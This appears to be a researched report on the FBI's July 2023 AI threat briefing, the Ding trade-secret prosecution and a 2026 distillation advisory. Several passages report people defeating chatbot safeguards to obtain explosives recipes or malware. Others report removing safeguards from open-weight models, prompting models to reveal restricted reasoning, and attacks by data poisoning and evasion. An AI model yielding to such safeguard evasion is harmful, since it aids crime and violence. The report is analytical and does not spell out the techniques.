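# The FBI's July 2023 briefing on AI threats from China and criminals

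## The FBI's role and its warnings about AI before the briefing

On 28 July 2023, senior officials of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the US government's main investigative agency, briefed reporters by conference call on threats involving artificial intelligence (AI). Speaking anonymously, they said that criminals and terrorists were already using AI tools and that China was trying to acquire American AI technology, data and talent. Their claims can now be checked against later events. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against organisations worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

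### The FBI's two duties

The FBI is both a law enforcement agency and an intelligence agency, roles that many countries give to separate bodies. As part of the Department of Justice, it may investigate any federal crime that the law does not assign exclusively to another agency. It also does counterintelligence, which means detecting and stopping spying by foreign states. Its Director therefore reports to both the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025). In its 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI calls itself the only US intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats at home.

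AI falls under both duties because an AI system can be stolen as well as misused. American law divides such theft into two offences, and the FBI's *Counterintelligence* page describes both. Theft of trade secrets means knowingly misappropriating a secret to benefit anyone other than its owner. Economic espionage means targeting or acquiring a trade secret to knowingly benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. An engineer who copies an AI company's training code and takes it to a competitor commits theft of trade secrets, whether the competitor is in California or Shanghai. The theft is economic espionage only if the engineer meant to benefit a foreign state, which investigators must also prove.

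Misuse of AI involves more of the bureau's divisions. The Cyber Division, which handles break-ins by state hackers and criminal groups, deals with gangs that use chatbots to write malicious software (malware). If an extremist asks a chatbot about explosives, the case falls to the Counterterrorism Division. Terrorism, foreign espionage and cybercrime have been the FBI's top three priorities, in that order, since 2002.

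The bureau had also been warning companies about spies for years before its warnings turned to AI. By early 2021 it had given more than a thousand briefings on economic espionage to businesses and industry leaders, using a short film based on a real case as training material. It told them that the people taking secrets from American universities and firms included "students and scientists" as well as professional spies. It estimated losses to foreign competitors at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but published the figure without explaining how it was calculated.

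### What a background briefing is

Reporters may publish what they learn at a background briefing but may not name the speakers. Under the State Department's rules for interviews, reporters may quote an official who speaks on background but must attribute the words to a "State Department official" or an "Administration official", whichever the official chooses. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has the same rule. Reports of the July 2023 briefing similarly identify their source as "a senior FBI official".

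In *AP's everyday work of seeking access to government information, with names attached*, Michael Oreskes of the Associated Press (AP) news agency argued that officials like anonymous briefings because they can present information without taking responsibility for it, which makes it hard for citizens to know whom to hold to account. AP believes anonymity should be reserved for people who could lose their job or their life by speaking, which is seldom the position of an official at an organised briefing. AP tells its reporters to ask for names. If the officials refuse, the reporters must judge whether the information is important and credible enough to publish anyway.

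Ari Fleischer, a press secretary to President George W. Bush, defended background briefings in *Government sources in the shadows* (The News Media & The Law, 2009), saying they give reporters a more detailed understanding than a named spokesman will. But he said they should be rare and in-depth, and that officials make a mockery of them by repeating the same thing on television an hour later. John Walcott, then a bureau chief for the McClatchy newspapers, thought the practice had got out of control and become a way to release information "that may or may not be accurate with no accountability". The same article describes a State Department call about talks with China that was planned on background. The department put the call on the record after a reporter pointed out that Chinese officials were briefing on the same talks on the record and asked which country was more open.

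The officials' anonymity in the July 2023 briefing is hard to justify by Fleischer's test for the claims about China, since the FBI's Director had publicly made the central accusation two days earlier. Readers lose more from anonymity when no named official had made the same claim. They cannot tell whether the speaker worked on espionage or cybercrime, or how close that person was to the cases, and nobody can ask the same official years later whether the claims proved correct. The FBI arranged the call, so it is fair to hold the bureau to what its officials said there.

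### Generative AI in mid-2023

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it widely known, came out eight months before the briefing. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the leading systems of that month as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, along with DALL-E 2 for images. Someone with no training could use them to produce a fluent letter in a foreign language, a short working program or a picture from a description. But they often made mistakes, and a user who wanted a longer piece of software generally had to assemble and correct it by hand.

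How a developer released a model mattered to the FBI. Most of the leading companies offered their models only as a service, which customers use over the internet while the model runs on the company's computers. The company keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with suitable computers could use to run the model. It can build in safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests, and it can close the accounts of customers who get around them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (officials in 2023 said "open-source"), run the model privately and alter it, including by training away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

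Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Meta had openly released some of its most advanced models, while most of the other large developers held back, sometimes citing misuse. Supporters of open release answered that it makes developers more accountable and lets many outsiders look for faults. Both sides had commercial motives.

Closed and open-weight models create different problems for investigators. Spies have a reason to steal a closed model's weights because they can't freely download them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no records, whereas one who uses a closed model leaves records with a company that the FBI can approach.

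### Warnings from January to June 2023

US officials voiced fears about Chinese AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 a commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the country to build up its AI skills to counter China. That October, counterintelligence officials warned executives, academics, and state and local governments about accepting Chinese investment or expertise in key industries, including AI.

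FBI Director Christopher Wray discussed China's AI programme at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, on 19 January 2023. He said the programme was "not constrained by the rule of law" and rested on "massive troves of intellectual property and sensitive data" that China had stolen over the years. If unchecked, China could use AI to further its hacking, intellectual property theft and repression of dissidents at home and abroad, according to *FBI chief is 'deeply concerned' by China's A.I. program* (Tucker, 2023). SC Media's *Cyber threats from China's AI program, Russia-Ukraine war emphasized by FBI director* also quotes Wray as saying that China already had a bigger hacking programme than any other nation.

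The Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Tucker noted that Beijing had repeatedly accused Washington of fearmongering and had attacked US intelligence for its assessments of China. The accusation at Davos was general, and Tucker's report includes no example of stolen data going into a particular Chinese model.

The next warning concerned ordinary crime and was better supported. On 5 June 2023 the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects reports from victims, published an alert on sextortion, which is extortion by threatening to publish sexual images of the victim. Offenders turned harmless photographs or videos into realistic sexual images, a form of deepfake. The material usually came from the victim's social media account, but some offenders asked the victim for it or recorded a video call. Some then demanded money,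 gift cards or real sexual images, and threatened to send the fakes to the victim's family and friends. Others posted the fakes on social media or pornographic sites to harass the victim. Many victims, including children, did not know the images existed until someone told them.

The FBI's alert *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content* noted an increase in such reports as of April 2023. It gave no number of victims, so the size of the increase is unknown, but the claim was based on complaints people had filed. The alert advised people to post fewer pictures, restrict who can see them, watch what children do online, and not expect payment to stop publication. CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public* cited the alert the month after it was issued as an example of what the officials on the call were describing.

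Wray spoke about AI again on 20 June, in a speech to two Atlanta clubs. He cited IC3 figures showing that losses from cybercrime had risen in a year from $6.9 billion to $10.3 billion, or nearly 50%. Rough Draft Atlanta, a local news outlet, reported the increase as part of the half of the speech that dealt with AI. But it is poor evidence about generative AI, because the $10.3 billion covers every kind of online crime in 2022, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year.

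### The White House commitments

On 21 July, a week before the briefing, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary promises about AI safety at the White House. Several of the promises covered the FBI's concerns. The companies agreed to test their systems before release for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to share information about attempts to get round safeguards, and to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The detailed version excluded AI-written text from the marking promise, which therefore did not cover phishing emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

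To prevent theft, the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to employees whose jobs required it, store the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect staff who might steal or leak them. Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal the companies' models, Ee and O'Brien reported, and the government had already briefed the leading laboratories on cybersecurity.

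The promises had large gaps. Where they mentioned particular models, the White House text limited them to future ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that wording excluded GPT-4 and every other model that a criminal could use or a spy could steal that summer. The companies also agreed on no rule for deciding when to publish a model's weights, because Meta and the others disagreed about it. There was no penalty for breaking a promise, and the White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations.

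### The Atlanta summit, 26 July 2023

Two days before the call, Wray and Bryan Vorndran, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, spoke at the bureau's Atlanta Cyber Threat Summit, where Wray gave a fuller version of the Davos argument. The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks* quotes him as saying that AI needs "cutting-edge innovation to build models, and lots of data to train them". Wray said China had spent years stealing both, so AI was "perfectly suited" to let it profit from the theft by turning what it had stolen into something more valuable. He said China would then use that AI to power "even more powerful hacking efforts". The argument implies a loop, since more hacking would give China more data and secrets for building its next system.

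China denied the allegations, Voice of America reported, without giving the denial in more detail.

The weakest part of Wray's argument is the connection between stolen data and better models. Chatbots like those of 2023 learned mainly from text that anyone could collect from the public internet, and a stolen file of medical or personnel records adds little to that. Such records are useful for picking targets and writing messages that will deceive them, and AI can help sort the records. Stolen algorithms, code and chip designs could speed up a rival's programme much more directly, so the argument is stronger for trade secrets than for the "massive troves of data" that Wray stressed.

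Wray cited a case of criminal use. A user of the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, had written malicious code with ChatGPT and then shown other criminals how to copy well-known types of malware and attack methods with its help. Wray called this "just the tip of the iceberg" and predicted that AI would soon give attackers more powerful and more adaptable tools. The case is more modest than the prediction, since the code reproduced existing kinds of malware, though people with less skill could now make them. It still shows that the safeguards of a closed model had not stopped a determined user.

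Vorndran was more cautious about attacks on AI systems themselves, which specialists call adversarial machine learning. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. He conceded that sophisticated attacks of this sort still appeared mostly in research papers. Two days later, the officials on the call nonetheless listed foreign interest in tainting commercial AI software among the bureau's concerns.

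## What FBI officials said on 28 July 2023, and how it was reported

No transcript of the July 2023 briefing appears to be public, so readers have to piece together what the officials said from news reports. The FBI could have published a transcript without naming the officials, as the White House did after briefing reporters on AI under similar rules in May 2023. That transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), identifies the speaker only as a "senior administration official".

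The lack of a transcript matters because reporters who heard the same sentence wrote it down differently. The Record reported that AI let beginners write malicious code and carry out low-level cyber activities "simultaneously". The fullest account of the call is Novinson's (2023) *FBI: Hackers Use AI for Sextortion, Explosives, Bad Websites*, written for the trade site GovInfoSecurity. It starts the next sentence with "simultaneously", so that AI helps beginners and, at the same time, helps skilled hackers, which makes more sense. CyberScoop quotes an official as saying that foreign states use "lucrative as well as diverse means to recruit such talent". Novinson's quotation of that sentence has only "diverse means" and doesn't mention money or recruitment.

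The reports also differ on how many people spoke. Voice of America and CyberScoop refer to officials in the plural, while The Record and Novinson mention only one.

According to Voice of America, the officials said they wanted to give the FBI's general view of the threat and were not reacting to any recent event. But the call came two days after Wray's speech in Atlanta and a week after the White House commitments, and it covered many of the same topics as both.

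### Crime

A senior official told reporters that "the bulk of the caseload" in the FBI's work on AI was criminals using AI models to further their traditional schemes, Voice of America reported. CyberScoop's report lists fraud against the elderly, ransom demands to family members, false identities and attempts to get past banks' security checks. The official gave no number of cases or victims for any of these crimes.

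AI changes these schemes mainly by making impersonation more convincing. In a fake ransom call, for example, the caller claims to be holding a relative captive, and a copy of the relative's voice makes the story easier to believe. Scripps News' *FBI warns of hackers using artificial intelligence to create malware* mentions voice generators that criminals used to pose as people the victim trusted. Some banks identify customers by voice or photograph, so the same tools could plausibly help a thief impersonate a customer. The official did not explain how the attacks on banks worked.

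The officials also described the deepfake sextortion that the FBI had warned about in June. Novinson reported that offenders used fabricated sexual images to coerce children into meeting further demands. An official said the FBI investigates such cases the same way whether AI or the child produced the images, and that offenders face the same punishment. According to Fox News, an official predicted that harassment and extortion with deepfake videos would become more common as more AI systems came into use.

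Insider trading is the least convincing item on the list. Fox News quotes the official saying that AI helps criminals to "enable insider trading or securities fraud", but neither Fox nor Voice of America, which also mentions insider trading, gives an example. Insider trading depends on confidential information about a company, which a chatbot could not normally supply. It is easier to see how AI could help with securities fraud, since false news about a company can move its share price and AI can write such news cheaply.

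#### Malware and the skill needed to write it

The official said AI had lowered the technical barriers for people with little experience, who could now write malicious code and carry out simple attacks. The official also said it helped skilled hackers develop malware faster, create new kinds of attack and deceive their targets more effectively, but conceded that AI was "still imperfect" at generating code.

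The Record noted that the official gave no specific examples of these activities. The closest thing to an example is the ChatGPT malware case that Wray had described in Atlanta, which supports the claim about beginners. The officials gave no evidence for the claim about skilled hackers and new attacks.

Officials were particularly worried about models that no company controls. Novinson reported three variants of the problem:

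- Criminals could train and develop their own models at home for little or no money, without the safeguards that large companies build in.
- More technical hackers had altered open-weight models to suit particular crimes.
- Some had explored or used models sold or shared on the dark web, which did things that legitimate companies' models would not.

The claim about training at home needs qualifying, because training a model as capable as GPT-4 from scratch cost far more than an ordinary criminal could afford. Adapting a finished model with a small amount of extra training was cheap by comparison, and Meta had released a strong candidate, Llama 2, ten days before the call. Tom's Hardware's *FBI: AI Makes it Easier for Hackers to Generate Attacks* cites Llama 2 as the latest such model, and gives WormGPT, a chatbot that hackers could rent by subscription, as an example of a criminal service.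 Both examples came from the website, and the FBI did not identify the models that criminals were using.

Tom's Guide's *FBI just issued new warning over AI malware attacks*, citing the technology magazine PCMag, reports that the official said hackers preferred free, customisable open-source tools. That preference is plausible, since a hacker who runs a model privately doesn't risk losing an account. But the only case the FBI had described publicly that week involved ChatGPT, a closed model.

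#### Fake websites

The most concrete observation on the call was that the FBI had seen a spread of fraudulent websites in recent months. The official said criminals had filled these sites with AI-generated posts, images and video and infected them with malware. AI supplies enough attractive material to make a worthless site look real. The malware could be of any kind, so these sites are not evidence that AI was writing it.

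Reports differ on how popular the sites were. Voice of America described them as having "millions of followers", while Fox News quotes the official as saying that "some of these sites or pages have more than a million followers". Novinson and Scripps also report more than a million. The lower figure is therefore safer, and it applies only to some of the sites. The word "pages" suggests that the official was including social media accounts, since ordinary websites do not have followers. Follower counts also don't show how many people were victims, because operators can buy fake followers and many real ones may never have downloaded anything.

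#### The absence of prosecutions

The Record reported that the official told reporters the bureau had not brought any AI-related cases to court. Fox News reported more narrowly that the official was unaware of any prosecutions over the fake websites, which the FBI was "actively investigating". The two accounts are compatible. The official may have answered two questions, or two reporters may have understood one answer differently.

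If The Record's broader version is right, no court had yet tested the evidence behind anything the officials said about AI crime. The claims could still be true, since ChatGPT was eight months old and federal investigations often take longer than that. Prosecutors can also charge someone with fraud or extortion without mentioning the software used, so a count of "AI-related" cases depends heavily on what the speaker includes. The Record's report does not define the term, so it is unclear whether the official also meant the theft of AI trade secrets.

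### Explosives and dangerous substances

The officials' claims about terrorism were more alarming and even harder to check. Voice of America reported that officials said violent extremists and "traditional terrorist actors" were experimenting with AI tools to find ways to make explosives. According to Scripps News' *FBI worried about AI and disinformation ahead of the 2024 election*, an official answered a reporter's question on the subject by saying that some people had "successfully elicited recipes or instructions for creating explosives".

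Some of them had boasted online about defeating the models' safeguards. The official said they had succeeded "in most cases or in a number of cases", which could mean very different success rates. The boasts are weak evidence of how often attempts succeeded, because people who fail have little reason to post about it. They do show that some users were trying, and the official's statement shows that the FBI believed some had succeeded.

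Getting an answer from a chatbot is also much easier than building a weapon. The officials did not say whether the instructions were correct, whether they went beyond what was already available online, or whether anyone had used them in a plot. Chatbots in 2023 often gave wrong answers that sounded certain, so an extremist who relied on one to make explosives could fail or be injured.

The reports differ on whether anyone was already seeking AI to produce chemical and biological substances. Novinson wrote that terrorists could use AI to simplify the production of such substances and make them more potent, while Scripps wrote that criminals and terrorists "are seeking" AI for that purpose. Both were paraphrasing the officials, and neither reported that anyone had succeeded.

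### What China wanted and how it tried to get it

The official singled out China, saying it was stealing American AI technology and data to advance its own AI programmes and support influence campaigns. Its targets were companies, universities and government research facilities. The Record and CyberScoop list algorithms, "data expertise" and computing infrastructure among the things foreign states were after, and Novinson adds training data and model weights. Several reports also mention people, and the official called American talent one of the most desirable parts of the "AI supply chain".

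These things differ in how a foreign state could get them and how useful they would be to it. Model weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them has a working model without having paid to train it. Algorithms and training data are also files, and would also help a rival build its next model. Computing infrastructure is mostly hardware, which can't be copied over the internet, so a state has to buy it, rent it, smuggle it or steal the designs. The United States had already banned the export of certain high-end chips to China. An experienced researcher brings knowledge that may not be in any file, such as which approaches a laboratory tried and abandoned.

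The officials described four routes: hacking, well-paid recruitment, lawful foreign investment and what they called nontraditional collectors. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) defines such a collector as someone who acquires technology or secrets to support a foreign government's goals but has no direct relationship with its intelligence service, which does not task, train or pay them. Collectors may be students, academics or business people, including American citizens, and may not know that they are helping a foreign state.

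In one of the bulletin's examples, a professor at China's Harbin Engineering University, who also lectured at an American university, wanted restricted technology that China considered important to its ambitions at sea. He set up a business in the United States, recruited insiders at an American technology company and created a joint venture to transfer the technology. In 2020 a court found him guilty of conspiring to steal trade secrets. The case had nothing to do with AI, but it involved both a university and a commercial investment.

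In *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland*, his written testimony to a House committee that November, Wray (2023) used the idea of nontraditional collection more broadly, to include foreign investment in critical industries and infiltration of supply chains as well as people unconnected to intelligence services.

Much of this is legal. A scientist may take a better-paid job in Beijing, and a Chinese fund may buy a stake in an American start-up if regulators allow it. Such moves break the law only if someone takes secrets or evades a restriction. CyberScoop reported that the methods were both legal and illegal, and one official spoke of efforts to "solicit and acquire" American technology. Voice of America opened its story by saying China was "pilfering" the technology, which describes only part of what the officials alleged.

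The mixture makes the accusation hard to measure. Voice of America also reported that China planned to become the world's leading AI power by 2030, and that American officials attributed much of its progress to technology it had stolen "or otherwise acquired". That phrase could cover published research and open-weight models, which anyone may use. The officials named no company that had lost technology to China and did not estimate how much of China's progress came from theft. A company deciding what to protect would have learned which assets interested foreign states, but not how those states most often acquired them.

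An official said that "if and when" adversaries acquired the technology, the FBI was concerned about their ability to use it in an event like the 2024 presidential election. The FBI was therefore not reporting an AI campaign against the election. The condition is strange, because a state could make false articles or pictures without stealing anything, using good tools that were already on sale or free to download. Protecting American laboratories could not have prevented such a campaign, though stolen technology might have improved one.

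### Attacks on AI systems and the term "model misalignment"

The official told reporters that the FBI saw two main risks, the "misuse of AI" and "model misalignment", according to The Record. The article explains misalignment as "tilting AI software toward undesirable results during development or deployment", which suggests deliberate tampering.

Specialists normally call a model misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, which can happen when everyone involved is honest but the training goes wrong. The Record describes something closer to adversarial machine learning. Fox News quotes the official on that subject, saying that researchers had shown AI models to be vulnerable to poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks during both training and deployment.

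Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. An evasion attack alters the model's input rather than the model itself, for example by slightly changing a malicious file so that an AI scanner classifies it as harmless. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data by querying the trained model. The official based the warning on researchers' demonstrations, which fits Vorndran's caution on the subject in Atlanta.

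The official used the words "model misalignment", but the explanation is in the reporter's own words, so either could be responsible for the unusual meaning. The official was probably talking about tampering, since both articles refer to development and deployment in similar ways. The distinction matters because a company can reduce tampering by checking its data and controlling who has access to its systems, but those precautions do little against a model that learned the wrong goals from clean data.

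### Work with companies and universities

One official told CyberScoop and other listeners that the FBI had a "productive and ongoing relationship" with AI-related companies. Officials also said that companies had been "very receptive" to working together, Fox News reported. But according to Scripps, a senior official acknowledged that the FBI hadn't "done significant outreach on the topic of AI".

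Scripps probably meant outreach to the press and public. The remark comes in a sentence about how rarely the FBI held such calls, and the same article later says the bureau was working with companies and academics. The two statements would then be consistent, since an agency can talk regularly to a few companies and seldom to anyone else. If the official meant companies, the relationship was productive only with the few the FBI had reached. Scripps paraphrased the admission, so its exact scope is uncertain.

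Most of the cooperation the reports describe concerned misuse. The FBI was asking companies and academics what AI could do and what harmful material it could produce, including instructions for explosives. It was working with AI firms to keep such instructions from the public. It was also developing ways to distinguish real images and recordings from generated ones, and notifying web hosting companies of illegal activity on their services. Scripps reported that an official admitted the technology was moving quickly and was hard to keep up with.

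The reports contain much less about protecting AI from spies. Universities were on the list of targets, but they otherwise appear only as places where the FBI went to learn about AI. None of the reports mentions a specific precaution that the officials asked a university or laboratory to take. Vorndran had asked businesses in Atlanta to share information and report threats. That advice was useful but general, and did not cover how a laboratory should guard its model weights or vet an investor.

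### Why the reports led with different threats

News outlets led their coverage of the call with different topics. Voice of America led with China's theft of technology, Fox News with criminals, The Record with foreign influence campaigns, and CyberScoop with the danger to people working at AI companies. Scripps led one article with the election and another with malware.

The officials declined to say which threat was worst, which left editors free to emphasize whichever suited their readers. "We don't necessarily have a particular prioritization of the threats," one said, according to The Record, adding that the FBI was looking at all of them equally across its divisions. Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster for audiences abroad, ran a story that the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reprinted the next day as *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology* (2023). A reader in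 Nairobi would have taken the call to be mainly about China, although the story included the official's statement that most of the caseload was criminal.

That statement is the best guide to where the FBI had most experience, and it supports Fox News's choice. It does not settle which threat was most serious, since one theft of model weights could matter more than hundreds of fraud cases. The Scripps article on the election had the weakest basis, because its headline was about something the officials feared might happen.

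Technology sites mostly focused on malware, and made it sound worse than the official had. Digital Trends (2023) used the headline "Hackers are using AI to create vicious malware, says FBI", which left out the concession that AI was still imperfect at writing code. Tom's Hardware wrote that the number of people using AI for such attacks was growing "at an alarming rate", though none of the reports contains a figure. The official it quoted was milder, saying that the FBI expected "these trends" to increase as more people adopted AI models.

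The same remark appears in Tom's Guide, which relied at least partly on PCMag, and Tom's Hardware does not say that its writer was on the call. The number of headlines about malware is therefore a poor measure of how long the officials discussed it.

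## Foreign acquisition of US AI and the FBI's outreach since the briefing

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had already uploaded about 14,000 pages of the company's internal documents to a personal account when FBI officials warned reporters about China in July 2023, but neither Google nor the FBI knew. His case is the fullest public test of the claim that insiders were taking American AI secrets to China. The court found that Ding stole trade secrets but did not find that he did so for the Chinese state.

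### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres where it trains AI models. In May 2022 a recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. Ding began copying files the same month, according to The Wire China. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Pasting removed the author names and folder details that Google's monitoring software checked for.

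By April 2023 he had transferred 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, a specialised network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They could have helped a rival build a data centre for training AI, but the department's list includes no model weights, so they did not contain a working model.

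Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. A defence expert found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the documents. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody.

Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding was in China looking for investors while an intern swiped his badge at the California office. He told the investigator he was not seeking another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents. The investigator closed the case. Google looked again only after an outsider told it in late December that Ding had pitched his own company, Zhisuan, at an investor event in Beijing. It referred the case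 to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next morning, a day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In February 2025 they raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that required them to link the theft to a foreign state. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours. Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government" and called the conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage.

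Seven months after that conviction, on 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He threw out the espionage counts because Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, while the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October. Chhabria had told prosecutors at an earlier hearing that it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from that later evidence. Ding did download the files to his own computer that December, but prosecutors had not argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. In the ruling, Chhabria called Ding's thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

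On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) put it at $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

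The government has continued to treat the case as a national security matter, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. They are Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, the investment firm that had backed Zhisuan; two MiraclePlus funds; and a related partnership. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged that Ding also deceived MiraclePlus, by inventing a reference from a Google vice-president. The sanctions law covers those who benefit from a theft as well as those who commit it, which may explain why MiraclePlus was sanctioned.

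Ding's case involved three of the routes that the officials described in 2023: a well-paid job offer, investment and a government talent programme. But Ding approached the Chinese state himself, applying to the talent programme, run by a district of Shanghai, months after he had taken the files. The investment also went into a Chinese start-up, whereas the officials had worried about Chinese investment in American ones.

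### Hacking and the breach at OpenAI

The best-known break-in at an American AI company happened before the July 2023 briefing, and the company, OpenAI, appears not to have told the FBI. Early that year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Cade Metz reported the breach in July 2024 in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*.

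Executives told staff and the board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken. Those may have been reasonable grounds for not telling the public, but they are weaker grounds for not telling the FBI, because working out who is behind an intrusion is one of the bureau's jobs and a company has far less intelligence to go on. When an official on the call three months later described the bureau's relationship with AI companies as "productive and ongoing", at least one of the most important of those companies had not told the bureau about a relevant incident.

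Chinese attempts to acquire US AI are better documented than successes. In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent OpenAI employees emails that carried malware and posed as requests for help from a ChatGPT user. The company said its security systems had blocked the emails. The attempt supports the officials' claim that AI companies were targets, though it yielded no known secrets.

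### Where Chinese AI researchers work

The officials called American talent one of the things China most wanted. The figures on researchers mostly show ordinary migration, and for years much of it was to the United States. For its *Global AI Talent Tracker*, MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

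China's share of those jobs had risen from 11% in 2019. The rise need not reflect successful recruitment, because a country that trains more researchers and has more AI companies will employ more of them even if nobody is lured home. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, looked more directly at whether researchers were leaving the United States. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, it found that 87 were still at American institutions.

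DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, also relied mainly on domestic talent. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 of its researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

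None of these studies recorded who had received a state grant or been approached by a recruiter, so they cannot rule out that Beijing targeted particular people. A few well-placed researchers could also have a large effect. But the figures do not support the idea that state recruitment was drawing large numbers of researchers away from American laboratories.

### The distillation advisory of September 2026

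By 2026 American officials were most concerned about distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method involves no spies or stolen files, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called this the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according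 to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

#### How it differs from theft

Distillation gives the copier a set of the model's answers, whereas stolen weights would provide a working model and stolen code would reveal the company's methods. The copier still needs chips, engineers and a capable model of its own to train on those answers. The resulting model imitates the original best on the kinds of question the copier asked. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

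The law is less clear for the same reason. A trade secret must be secret, so a chatbot's answers, which go to any customer who asks, may not qualify. Copyright is little help because American law protects only work with a human author. The clearest breach is of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as likewise describing "unauthorized access" that violated the companies' terms of use.

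The agencies also said DeepSeek had written prompts to make models reveal their step-by-step reasoning, which providers restrict. They described fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. Prosecutors would have a stronger case over this kind of deception than over the training itself.

CyberScoop noted that authors, artists and news organisations are suing the American companies for training on copyrighted work without permission. This weakens any general claim by the companies that a developer needs consent to learn from someone else's output, though it does not make fraudulent accounts acceptable.

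#### The evidence

The advisory listed the American models that each company had used and the skills it had sought, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which the agencies took as a sign that the company already had the infrastructure in place. StepFun spread its requests across pools of employee accounts.

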